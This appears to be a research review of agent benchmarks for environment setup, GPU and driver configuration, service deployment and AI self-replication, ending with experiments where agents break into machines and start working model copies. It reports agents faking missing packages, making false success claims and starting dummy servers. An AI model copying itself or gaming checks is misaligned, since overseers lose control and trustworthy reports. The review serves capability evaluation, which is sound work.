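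The usual reason is that the agent checked only that the software was installed, not that it worked. An installation test can show that the files are in place, a package imports, or a command finished without an error. To test function, the agent has to run the program and have it do what its users need. *EnvAgent*'s benchmark scores installation and function separately, along with a more basic check that the necessary files and settings exist.

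*SetupX* includes a clear example of the difference. TerminusDB is a database, and programs send it requests through its Python client library. The client can install correctly and pass many of its tests with no database running, but it is useless without one. SetupX's agent noticed that some tests expected a server on the same machine, so it started one, confirmed that it responded, and ran the tests that use it. Of these, 122 passed and 5 were skipped. Qwen Code, a general coding agent, also started the server and installed the client. It then listed 1,499 tests but stopped without running the ones that connect to the database, so it had no evidence that its setup worked, though it may well have.

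The same difference appeared in 22 setups that each involved several repositories. Human evaluators judged 17 of each agent's setups at least mostly successful, but gave the top rating to six of SetupX's and one of Qwen Code's.

One remedy is to have a separate agent check the environment. In SetupX, a "prosecutor" agent looks for faults in the finished environment, and a "judge" agent runs commands to see whether each accusation is true. *RepoLaunch* (2026) also uses a verifying agent, and when people examined 100 of the builds it had accepted, only two were incomplete. But a checker that relies on tests can still accept an environment in which the setup agent has faked a missing package, as SetupX's checker mostly did in Matter's experiments.

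Judging from Matter's logs, these agents seem not to have simply misunderstood the task. One recalled the rule against writing a replacement but wrote one anyway, explaining that "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." The agents cheated when no honest repair existed, but they could make proper repairs when the answers were available. When Matter removed components from three real projects but left the answers in public sources, SetupX restored all three correctly.

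In a simpler harness, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each faked the package in all 16 runs on impossible tasks. Offering them a tool for reporting problems changed nothing, because neither model used it. Both models stopped faking the package when Matter combined the tool with an explicit ban on replacements and ended the run as soon as an agent reported a problem. Evaluators should therefore be wary of an agent's claim to have started a working copy of itself, especially if the test rewards the agent for saying so.

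### A machine with no instructions

An agent that reaches an unknown machine will probably have good documentation for its inference server, but it won't have instructions for running the server on that particular machine. The driver may be old, the disk nearly full, or the account unable to install system packages. The agent has to discover these problems by inspecting the machine and reading errors. Diagnosis therefore matters more than in most benchmarks, where the container is standard and the difficulty lies mainly in the project.

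The remaining failures in EnvPilot's best run give some idea of what would go wrong. Of 25 failed tasks, 60% involved the wrong version of a language or tool, or a shell not set up to find it. Another 16% came from container restrictions, such as one that prevented a browser from starting, and 16% from compiled libraries that did not match the system. These problems depend at least partly on the machine, and better project documentation would not remove all of them.

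Sometimes the sensible repair is to change the plan. ERPNext, a business application in *SetupX*'s tests, needed Python 3.14 on a machine that had 3.11. Qwen Code went ahead with 3.11 and got a syntax error. SetupX's agent noticed the mismatch, installed Python 3.13 and chose an older release of ERPNext, which then imported correctly. The application's database never started, so the setup only partly succeeded. An agent copying itself might likewise choose an older inference server to suit an old driver, and it would also have to test the result.

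An agent can easily test a copied model by sending it a question and checking whether a sensible answer comes back, a much clearer test than most software allows. A failed start is harder to handle because the copy isn't running yet and so can't diagnose the problem. The original has to make the repair from outside and stay connected until the copy answers. If the copy later fails to come back after a restart, as it might if it relies on temporary settings, it will stay down unless another copy or a person can still reach the machine.

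## Setting up research code, graphics processors and drivers

Most of the projects in the benchmarks described so far need only an ordinary processor. Machine-learning research code and large copied models usually also need a GPU. A GPU requires several extra layers of software with compatible versions, and the package manager controls only some of them.

### The layers between a model and its GPU

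From the bottom up, the layers are as follows:

1. The GPU itself.
2. The driver, through which the operating system and other programs use the GPU. Part of it runs in the operating system's kernel, so installing it normally takes administrator rights, and a container has to rely on the driver already on the machine.
3. The CUDA runtime and libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural networks.
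4. The framework, usually PyTorch, which supplies the building blocks of a model.
5. The model's own code, sometimes with extra GPU routines that someone has to compile.

Versions have to match because each layer contains compiled code that calls the layer below. According to NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, a newer driver can run software built for an older version of CUDA, but an older driver can run software built for a newer version only within limits. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* gives the minimum driver as version 450 for CUDA 11, 525 for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13. A driver that meets the minimum can run most programs built for any CUDA release with the same first number. The exceptions are programs that use features found only in later drivers or ship GPU code as PTX, an intermediate form that the driver must finish compiling. The libraries also depend on one another.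 For example, each version of cuDNN needs a certain version of cuBLAS.

PyTorch packages include their own CUDA runtime, as a reply in the forum thread *Version compatibility issue* explains, so the user only has to supply a suitable driver. Extra compiled routines break more easily because they have to match both the PyTorch and CUDA versions.

### A driver that is too old

A user of the inference server vLLM describes a typical mismatch in *Install using --torch-backend=cu129 but try to import cu13*. The machine had driver 535, which the user could not upgrade at the time. With the latest CUDA build, PyTorch reported that the driver was too old and that it had "found version 12020", meaning CUDA 12.2, the newest version that driver 535 fully supports. The driver was in fact too old for CUDA 13, which needs driver 580.

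When the user asked for a CUDA 12.9 build instead, Python gave a different error because it could not find libcudart.so.13, the CUDA 13 runtime. The request had apparently changed PyTorch but not vLLM, which was still a CUDA 13 build. The message is rather misleading, because the obvious fix, installing the missing file, would probably just bring back the earlier error, since the driver still can't run CUDA 13.

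The user could upgrade the driver, install CUDA 12 builds of both programs, or add a compatibility package. Upgrading the driver is the cleanest fix, but some users don't have permission to do it. The person who replied in the thread recommended builds for CUDA 12.1 or 12.2. NVIDIA's table is less strict. It lists a minimum driver version of 525, so most CUDA 12 builds should work with version 535.

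The compatibility package lets an older driver run CUDA 13 software. KAUST's *cuda13 forward compatibility* instructs users of the university's computing centre to install the package in their own environment and add its folder to the library search path. This leaves the system's CUDA installation unchanged, but the folder has to be on that path before every launch.

Mismatches like this have probably become more common in 2026. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* warns that the ordinary install command now downloads a CUDA 13 build, which may fail on machines with CUDA 12 drivers. PyTorch also offers a CUDA 12.6 build for older machines, but its *Notice* (2026) says this build will end with version 2.15. Owners of three older generations of GPU will then have to stay on an earlier version or compile PyTorch themselves.

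### How well agents set up research code

*EnvAgent*, *ResearchEnvBench* and *DeployBench*, three benchmarks from 2026, test agents on research code. The agents start on quite different machines in each, and only *DeployBench* has the agent install the GPU driver.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting machine | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EnvAgent* | 54 repositories | Prepared server, on which the agent writes a Dockerfile | The container image builds and runs |
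| *ResearchEnvBench* | 44 AI repositories | Container with the driver, but no PyTorch or CUDA toolkit | The project's own training or inference program runs |
| *DeployBench* | 51 tasks from published papers | New cloud machine without a driver, and no use of Docker | A shortened experiment from the paper gives the expected output |

*EnvAgent* has the least to do with GPUs. Its repositories include 33 popular open-source projects and 21 research projects. The paper does not specify whether the servers had GPU drivers, but the agent only wrote a Dockerfile, so it did not have to install them.

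EnvAgent is also the name of a setup system, which writes a Dockerfile and revises it after each error. Its designers compared it with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, using the same models. They chose older, cheaper models because a strong model would make the harness's contribution harder to see. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent produced 49 working environments and Claude Code produced 25. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they produced 41 and 20. With GPT-4.1, EnvAgent produced 48 and Codex produced 21. With GPT-4.1 mini, they produced 36 and 28.

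The general agents' runs averaged 23 to 84 seconds, while EnvAgent's took 12 to 43 minutes. The agents were prompted to write a Dockerfile but not to build and test it. The large gap is therefore probably due more to testing and retrying than to any weakness in the general agents.

A composite score multiplies the share of working environments by how well those environments did on more detailed checks. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.0% in EnvAgent and 30.1% in Claude Code. However, the scores are not entirely reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up 35 of the 54 projects, so its composite score cannot exceed 64.8%, but the published figure is 66.8%.

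*EnvAgent* also reports a smaller trial on choosing hardware. The system used the repositories of nine projects to estimate how much GPU memory each would need. Codex's estimate was lower than EnvAgent's for eight of the nine, and Claude Code's was lower for four. Both estimated that two of the projects needed no GPU. This is weak evidence because EnvAgent's figures are also a model's estimates, but such underestimates would matter to an agent renting a machine to run its own weights.

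### From a visible GPU to a running program

The projects in *ResearchEnvBench* are much closer to the software a copied model needs. All date from 2024 or later, 43 of the 44 can run on a GPU, and some are programs for running language models. The container had two consumer GPUs and driver version 550. The benchmark checks whether PyTorch can see a GPU, then whether the project's own program runs on one GPU and on several. It also counts how often an agent claims something worked when it did not.

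| Harness and model | GPU visible | Runs on one GPU | Runs on several GPUs | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 79.5% | 44.2% | 34.4% | 4 |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 90.9% | 48.8% | 37.5% | 17 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 41.9% | 37.5% | 20 |
| NexAU, DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 93.2% | 48.8% | 34.4% | 14 |

All four agents were good at matching PyTorch to the driver, but the project then ran on a GPU in only about half of those cases. The agents differed by at most three projects on one GPU, which could easily be chance. Codex made fewer false claims mainly because it more often left a field blank when it was unsure.

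Many of the failures involved the extra GPU routines in the top layer. Sapiens, a computer-vision project from Facebook's research group, needs the mmcv library. The library's main package imported without trouble, but training also requires compiled routines that match the installed PyTorch and CUDA versions. Two agents each worked on the project for over ten minutes and built an environment of more than 11 GB, but both failed because those routines were missing. LMCache, which speeds up language-model servers, also failed because of missing compiled code.

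The starting driver, version 550, is too old for CUDA 13, so an agent that used PyTorch's ordinary install command today would get a build that the driver doesn't support. Matching PyTorch to the driver has probably become harder since these tests, even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

### Starting without a driver

*DeployBench* gives the agent a paper, its code and a new machine with administrator rights. Tasks that need a GPU run on a machine with one 24 GB data-centre GPU and no driver installed. The papers date from 2008 to 2025, and agents have between 10 and 60 minutes, depending on the task. For AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models with less compute, the hidden test trains a real model for three steps on 64 examples and checks for the files the method should produce. The designers confirmed that their own setup scripts passed all 51 tests.

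All five models used the OpenHands harness. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | All tasks (51) | AI (25) | Computer systems (19) | Scientific computing (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 52.0% | 52.6% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 32.0% | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 16.0% | 31.6% | 57.1% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 8.0% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
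| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% |

Of the 25 AI tasks, 22 need a GPU. GPT-5.3-Codex did as well on the AI tasks as on the computer systems tasks, while the other four models did worse on the AI tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ by two tasks overall but by five on AI, so models with similar overall scores can differ more in the skill that matters most for running a copied model. With 25 AI tasks, some of that difference could be luck.

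GPU problems rarely occurred alone. An automatic analysis found dependency problems in 41 of the 50 tasks that at least one model failed, and GPU problems in 23. In one task, based on the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, agents had the wrong version of an obsolete framework, no CUDA toolkit and the wrong version of another library.

In the AdaLoRA task, GPT-5.3-Codex installed a CUDA build of PyTorch and the AdaLoRA library, tested them on a toy model and reported success. The hidden test failed because an ordinary Python package was missing. This is one of many cases in which an agent stopped too early, but the instructions may be part of the reason. Agents were told to "run a simple smoke test" and not to run the full experiments, so an agent could follow the instructions fairly closely and still fail. The number of premature stops may therefore overstate how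 badly these models judge their own work.

### Fifteen months of progress on published research

The clearest record of progress over time comes from an older benchmark, *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether agents can rerun the code from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine and answer questions about the results. Each paper has three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the agent receives the finished output and only has to find the answers. At the medium level, it gets a Dockerfile and has to run it. At the hard level, it has to install everything without a Dockerfile and find the right command.

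The best agent, using GPT-4o, solved 60.0% of the easy tasks, 57.8% of the medium ones and 21.5% of the hard ones. Having to run a ready-made environment, as in the medium tasks, barely lowered its success rate, but having to build the environment, as in the hard tasks, cut the rate by more than half. Agents often tried repeatedly to install the same library. On a separate set of papers, raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task improved the score on hard tasks only from 26% to 31%.

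Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the rise in CORE-Bench scores from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8%, or 95.5% after people checked the grading. One of the benchmark's creators announced the result in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

The model was only one reason for the increase. In the benchmark's standard harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Moving it to Claude Code raised this to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The graders had rejected tiny rounding differences and valid alternative methods, and one task had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. Claude Opus 4.1, however, scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the standard harness. *DeployBench* used a single harness, so its scores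 may also be well below what the same models could achieve.

*CORE-Bench* also uses research code that is unusually easy to run. All of its papers come from CodeOcean, a service that stores code together with a working environment, and Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes and whose results they could reproduce themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a clear selection bias. Ordinary research code is often harder to get working. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which people fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

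This may partly explain why the best score on *DeployBench* was only 51% half a year after *CORE-Bench* was solved. The *DeployBench* scores are probably out of date, because stronger models have appeared since and *CORE-Bench* went from hard to solved quickly.

### How close this comes to installing an inference server

An inference server needs the same driver, CUDA libraries and framework as research code, and it can fail in the same ways, even when it comes commercially packaged. Red Hat's *RHAIIS*, a support page for the company's inference server, lists the "too old" driver error for customers trying to run two large models.

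The top layers are much easier to set up for an inference server than for research code. An inference server's developers publish instructions and compiled packages, and many users report errors in public, whereas a research project may have had no maintenance since its paper came out. vLLM's installer can often pick the right build for the machine, and an experimental installer for PyTorch does the same. Starting vLLM on a supported machine should not require the kind of repairs GPT-5.3-Codex made in one *DeployBench* task. The task involved a 2011 storage system that relied on functions since removed from a library, and the model got it working by writing a 52-line replacement and changing eight other files.

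Drivers can make an inference server harder to set up than old research code. New drivers run old CUDA software, so old code on a new machine mostly has problems with frameworks and compilers. With a copied model, the driver is more likely to be a problem, because recent models often need recent serving software and the available machine may have a driver too old to run it. An earlier version of the serving software would help only if it supported the model.

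In *ResearchEnvBench*, agents made the GPU visible in 80% to 93% of projects, but got the project's own program running on it in only 42% to 49%. The most relevant figure for replication is probably somewhere between these two main results, because a visible GPU isn't enough to run a model, but many of the later failures came from missing routines that a packaged inference server normally includes. A low score on research code is thus only weak evidence that an agent could not start a copy of a model, especially on a machine that already has a suitable driver.

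## Deploying services and cloud infrastructure

Unlike the research code in the previous section, which only had to run once, a service has to keep answering requests, perhaps for months, and recover when something it depends on fails. SetupBench's database tasks tested a small part of this, since agents had to leave a database running. A copied model needs at least a simple version of this skill, because the inference server it runs on is also a service.

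### What a service needs

In one *FDE-Bench* task, the agent has to deploy a depot's stock system, which has three services: an API that receives requests from tablets in the yard, a database of parts, and Prometheus, used here to count the requests. The agent is given the application code and a specification, and has to supply nearly everything else.

Each service listens on a numbered port, which lets one machine host several services. The API uses port 8000 inside its container, and the agent has to make it reachable from outside on port 18400. The API also needs a password for the database, which the agent must supply without storing it in plain text. Replacing a container normally deletes its files, so the parts list needs storage that outlasts the container. The agent also has to create the database's tables before the first request arrives.

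The order in which services start often causes problems. If the API starts before the database is ready, it may crash or return errors. A health check is a request that another program sends regularly to find out whether a service is working. In this task, the API must return the code 200 when it can serve the parts list and 503 when it can't. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on one or more machines, uses such checks to decide when to send traffic to a container and when to restart it. A check that always returns 200 doesn't show whether the API is working. When the benchmark's designers tried one as a cheat, it passed the readiness test, and only later tests detected it.

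A copied model needs much less than this. It can run without a database, and its weights are files that never change. However, a large model can take minutes to load, and a harness that sends its first request before loading finishes will get an error.

### How often agents get a service running

*FDE-Bench* gave seven models one attempt at each of 136 tasks. To grade an attempt, the benchmark shuts down whatever the agent left running and rebuilds the system from the agent's files, so a service that the agent started by hand does not count. The table pools all 952 attempts and gives the success rate at each stage among the attempts that reached it.

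| Stage | What has to work | Attempts that reached it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The container images build | 952 | 94.5% |
| Readiness | The services start and stay up | 900 | 87.8% |
| Behaviour | Requests get the right answers and alerts work | 790 | 87.7% |
| Specification | Other rules, such as no plain-text passwords | 693 | 92.2% |

No stage is very hard, but failures accumulate across the stages, and only 67% of attempts passed all four. Individual models solved 52.9% to 75.0% of the tasks. These were mostly cheaper models, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 solved 11 of 12 tasks in a small separate trial.

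The models solved 82.0% of the tasks that began with a broken configuration and 51.3% of those where they had to write a new one. The two groups contain different tasks, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that brought its own working configuration files to a new machine would mostly be repairing them, which seems easier than writing new ones.

### ABC-Bench

A deployment can also fail because the program itself is wrong. In *ABC-Bench*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of failure. Their 224 tasks come from open-source backends (the server-side parts of web applications) written in eight programming languages. An automated pipeline removed some code from each working project, and the agent has to replace it. In 92 tasks, the pipeline also removed the environment files, so the agent has to write a Dockerfile too. The benchmark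 then starts the service in a separate container and sends it web requests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score at 63.2%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 50.1% and GPT-5 at 49.4%. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 8.3%. These models all date from 2025, so current ones would presumably do better.

For the 92 environment tasks, Yang and colleagues measured how often the service built and started, and how often the services that started passed the functional tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 78% on the first measure and 80% on the second. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half of their services to start, but over 80% of those passed. Their code was apparently about as good as Claude's, and most of their failures happened before testing.

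This separation is imperfect because a syntax error in the agent's own code can also stop a service from starting, and the services that do start may belong to easier projects. Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5 solved about half of the full benchmark in OpenHands but under 20% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

The first measure is more relevant to replication, because a copied model would normally use an inference server that other people had already written and tested. An evaluator could not tell from GPT-5's overall score alone whether the model was weak at coding or at getting services to start.

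### Describing a cloud server in a file

The tests described so far all give the agent a machine. In the cloud, an agent with the right access can also create the machine, its network and its permissions. People can do this by clicking through a website, but large organisations mostly use infrastructure as code, in which text files describe the resources and a tool creates them. In Terraform, a common tool for this, the file describes the intended result and the software determines the steps needed to reach it.

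Here is a simplified file for one server and one network rule in Amazon's cloud, AWS:

```
resource "aws_security_group" "web" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "server" {
  ami                    = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
  instance_type          = "t3.small"
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.web.id]
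}
```

The first block lets any address connect to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The second describes a small server that starts from a saved disk image and uses that rule.

The operator first uses Terraform to generate a plan. Terraform compares the file with what already exists and lists the changes it would make, in this case two resources to add and none to change or destroy. The operator then applies the plan. Terraform sends the requests to AWS, creating the rule before the server because the server refers to it, and records what it has created. Finally, the operator checks the result, for instance by sending the server a web request.

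The check is necessary because the first two steps don't reveal a fault in this file. AWS normally lets a new server make outgoing connections, but Terraform removes that permission unless the file includes a rule allowing them. The server can answer visitors but can't download anything, so a start-up script that installs packages will fail. The fix is to add a rule for outgoing traffic and run the cycle again. The new plan will change the network rule but not the server.

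The real infrastructure can also stop matching the file, for example when a colleague edits the rule on the AWS website. Engineers call this drift. Drift is a particular problem for agents that rely on what they read earlier. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) argues that even capable agents need a system that keeps their reasoning tied to the cloud's actual state.

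### Scores on infrastructure as code

In 2024, *IaC-Eval* tested models on 458 descriptions of AWS infrastructure. GPT-4 wrote a correct Terraform file for 19.36% of them, whereas it solved 86.6% of a set of ordinary Python problems. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of the benchmark's reference solutions still produced a valid plan.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) repaired and updated 186 of the tasks. To pass, a file has to be valid, produce a plan, and then satisfy rules that check whether it describes the requested infrastructure. The table shows where the files failed.

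| Model and method | Invalid file | No plan | Broke the rules | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, one attempt | 144 | 7 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 76 | 15 | 18 | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 28 | 14 | 28 | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 27 | 19 | 9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o with documentation and three retries | 8 | 7 | 14 | 84.4% |

GPT-4o with documentation did better than the newer GPT-5.4 without it. Most coding agents can look things up and retry, so the last row is probably the best guide to what they can do, and a stronger model would presumably score higher. Some of the remaining failures were also unfair, because the rules required particular names that the instructions had never mentioned. When Jouini showed GPT-4o the rules, 11 of its last 14 rule failures disappeared for this reason.

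Permissions were the weakest area. With documentation and retries, GPT-4o solved 56% of the tasks centred on IAM, the AWS permission system, compared with at least 83% in each of the six other service groups Jouini reported. An IAM file must contain a precisely worded policy and link it correctly to other resources.

*Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing and changing infrastructure files in three formats, including Terraform. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues) tests models on editing existing infrastructure code from real projects, and reports that they struggled. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz ran security scanners on Terraform files written by seven models and found that writing valid files and writing secure ones were largely separate abilities. A company needs files that are both valid and secure, but a copied model can still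 run on an insecure server.

### Keeping a service running

Once a service is running, operations work consists largely of finding and repairing faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures created in running applications. Between 40.4% and 78.5% of the repairs succeeded, depending on the agent and model.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of newer models. It gave agents an hour for each of 20 repair tasks in business applications running on Kubernetes. Twelve of the tasks involved more than one fault. After the agent finished, the benchmark kept sending traffic for three minutes and either restarted the affected service or triggered the problem again. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54%.

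Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent had repaired the fault but stopped before the service recovered, for instance while a backlog of work remained. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety condition, often by making a further change after the repair. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while more than doubling the cost.

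Repairs that don't survive a restart are a problem in other tests too. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The resulting systems passed 91.5% of checks on whether they worked, 80.9% on whether the result would last, and 38.9% on cleanup. Each group of checks covers a different mix of tasks, and the cleanup checks come from only two, so the figures don't follow the same tasks through successive stages. A copied model would need its setup to last, but leftover files and old settings would rarely stop it from running.

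*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It injected about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at any time, and called the agent every two minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark removed them, and a fixed set of rules with no language model did as well on repair as any agent. But the schedule was deliberately harsh and the models were fairly cheap. One inference server would seldom have this many faults at once, so the result is weak evidence that an agent couldn't keep one running.

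### What the tests simulate

Researchers have good reasons not to give agents a real cloud account. *IaC Generation with LLMs* warns that experiments connected to AWS can accidentally create real resources. Cloud systems also change without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. According to *FDE-Bench*, this is why *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a benchmark of software building and operations, leaves out infrastructure management.

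As a result, each test replaces some of the difficult parts:

- *FDE-Bench* runs Kubernetes on a single machine and uses no real credentials or outside services.
- Jouini's tests stop at the plan and the rules, so no server ever starts.
- *InfraBench* uses real machines but gives the agent full administrator rights. Its designers plan to add managed cloud services, where the agent would also have to deal with the provider's networking and permissions.
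- *Incident-Arena* runs on rented AWS servers and limits what the agent may change, but the researchers rent the servers and grant the permissions.

A valid plan can still fail when Terraform applies it. The account may have reached its GPU limit, the provider may have no GPUs free in that region, or the agent's credentials may not allow it to create a server. These problems are probably more common with the large GPU servers that a copied model might need than with the small web servers in most of these tasks. None of the tests requires the agent to pay for its servers, although a cloud server is billed for as long as it exists.

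Mistakes also do less harm in a test, because the benchmark can restart from a fresh copy. In *InfraBench*, some agents deleted live database copies or wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group. On real infrastructure, an agent might not be able to undo such mistakes, and it could lose the only machine it had.

The scores from these simulations are a reasonable guide to whether an agent could deploy a service if it already has a funded account with broad permissions, because the simulations leave out relatively little in that case. They show much less about an agent starting with nothing, which would first have to obtain the account and the money. A low score on infrastructure as code is only weak evidence that an agent couldn't replicate, because an agent that already has access to a suitable server can start a copy there without writing any Terraform.

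## Copying a model to another server and getting it to answer

Since late 2024, researchers have tested directly whether agents can make working copies of AI models, at first by giving the agent access to the target machine and later by requiring it to break in.

### Agents that already had access

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports the test with the most models. The researchers, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, tried 32 open-weight models ten times each. The agent ran in one container and had the login for a service, modelled on Google's cloud, that could start a second one. The researchers told the agent to replicate itself in the second container but did not explain how. A trial succeeded if the inference server and the harness were both running there and the copy replied to a greeting.

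The agent's project folder contained a script for starting the inference server, and the second container came with an 80 GB GPU and basic software tools. But the researchers had left some necessary packages off the project's list of dependencies, so the agent had to identify and install them. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, mainly because their weights took longer to copy, and the rest had 40 minutes.

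Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each succeeded seven times out of ten. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has under 15 billion parameters and can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. These three models date from 2024 and are very weak by current standards.

In one of Mistral-Large's successful trials, the hard part was working out how to start the inference server, which took the same kind of diagnosis as ordinary setup. The model tried uvicorn, a program that runs Python web services, but the shell could not find it. After the model corrected the shell's search path, uvicorn ran but could not find the module it was supposed to load. The model guessed another module, read the file and saw that it was wrong too. It then searched the project for files that mentioned uvicorn, found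 the right module and started the server.

The researchers labelled obstacles like these in the trials of ten models. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct overcame about 90% of its obstacles. Mistral-Large overcame about twice the share that Mistral-Nemo did. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model from the same company, never replicated.

However, larger models tend to be better at everything. The success rate had a correlation of 0.69 with a model's average score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The correlation was 0.70 for the coding part of LiveBench and 0.71 for the language part. Because these figures are so close, the study gives little reason to think that coding skill predicts replication better than general ability does. LiveBench has no category for environment setup, so the study can't show whether setup skill is a better predictor.

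The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct after making the second container harder to use. They removed PyTorch or the package installer, let other programs occupy the ports, or left too little disk space. The paper gives examples of the agent replicating in each case, by installing the missing tools, stopping the other programs or deleting existing files, but it gives no success rates for these tests.

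### The criticism of the group's earlier paper

The same group had already published a smaller experiment. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copied itself in nine of ten trials and Llama3.1-70B-Instruct in five of ten.

Critics of this paper objected mainly to its statistics, because ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 76% for five successes in ten and 60% to 98% for nine in ten, so the data don't establish that Qwen was better than Llama. The paper also described two more alarming scenarios, including one in which the copy had to copy itself again, but did not report how often the agents succeeded in them.

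This criticism weakens the percentages more than the main claim, since a single genuine success shows that a model can do the task. A more serious problem for measuring setup skill is that, in the ten trials, the agent only had to start a second copy on the machine it was already using, where the necessary software was presumably installed. The 2025 paper used a much better test, a separate container with missing packages. But it also ran only ten trials per model, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 models that never replicated might be able to.

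In one of the failures in the earlier paper, the agent could not start the new inference server, suspected that two programs were competing for the same port, and shut down the server running its own model. In three others, Llama did not recognise that a copy needs an inference server, and either kept struggling with a copy that did not respond or started a dummy server in place of the real one. The dummy servers resemble the fake packages in Matter's experiments.

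### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade Research, made the agent gain access by itself. They built web applications that each had one security flaw and put them on the target machine. The agent had to get in through the flaw and then install a working model. They ran over 1,000 experiments and tracked eight milestones. Four concern access: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in, and getting administrator rights. The other four concern the copy:

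1. The agent finds the model files on its own machine.
2. It gets the weights onto the target.
3. It starts vLLM, the inference server, on the target.
4. The copied model answers a request.

A run succeeded if it reached the last milestone.

Four open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Three Claude models and three GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead because, as Min (2026) explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, their own weights are not publicly available. A successful Claude run therefore left behind a working Qwen model, which would probably be less able than Claude to continue the process. This setup is useful for testing setup skill because all six closed models had to install the same model. It doesn't show that Claude or GPT could obtain its own weights, or run them if it did.

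The Qwen models split the work between two agents, while Claude and GPT used one agent for the whole job. The first Qwen agent gained access and then launched a second to do the copying. The second agent started with an empty context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

Many runs ended because the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time and Qwen3.5-122B 62%, while the three Claude models refused between 0% and 14%. Air and colleagues exclude these runs from their main figures, which makes sense for a study of capability. Counting refusals as failures would lower Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 81% to 72% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. Qwen3.5-122B's refusal rate also varied, from 0% in a second set of runs to 78% in a third, which Air and colleagues attribute to the target's name appearing in the prompt.

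### Where three generations of Claude lost runs

Claude Opus 4 (released May 2025), Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gained administrator access in 97% to 100% of the runs they did not refuse, but ended with a responding copy in 6%, 16% and 81%, respectively. The table shows where the other runs failed. Each entry counts only the runs that completed the previous stage.

| Stage | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
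|---|---|---|---|
| Gained administrator access | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Found the model files | 35 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 35 |
| Transferred the weights | 8 of 35 | 32 of 37 | 35 of 35 |
| Started the inference server | 4 of 8 | 26 of 32 | 34 of 35 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 of 4 | 6 of 26 | 29 of 34 |
| Whole task | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

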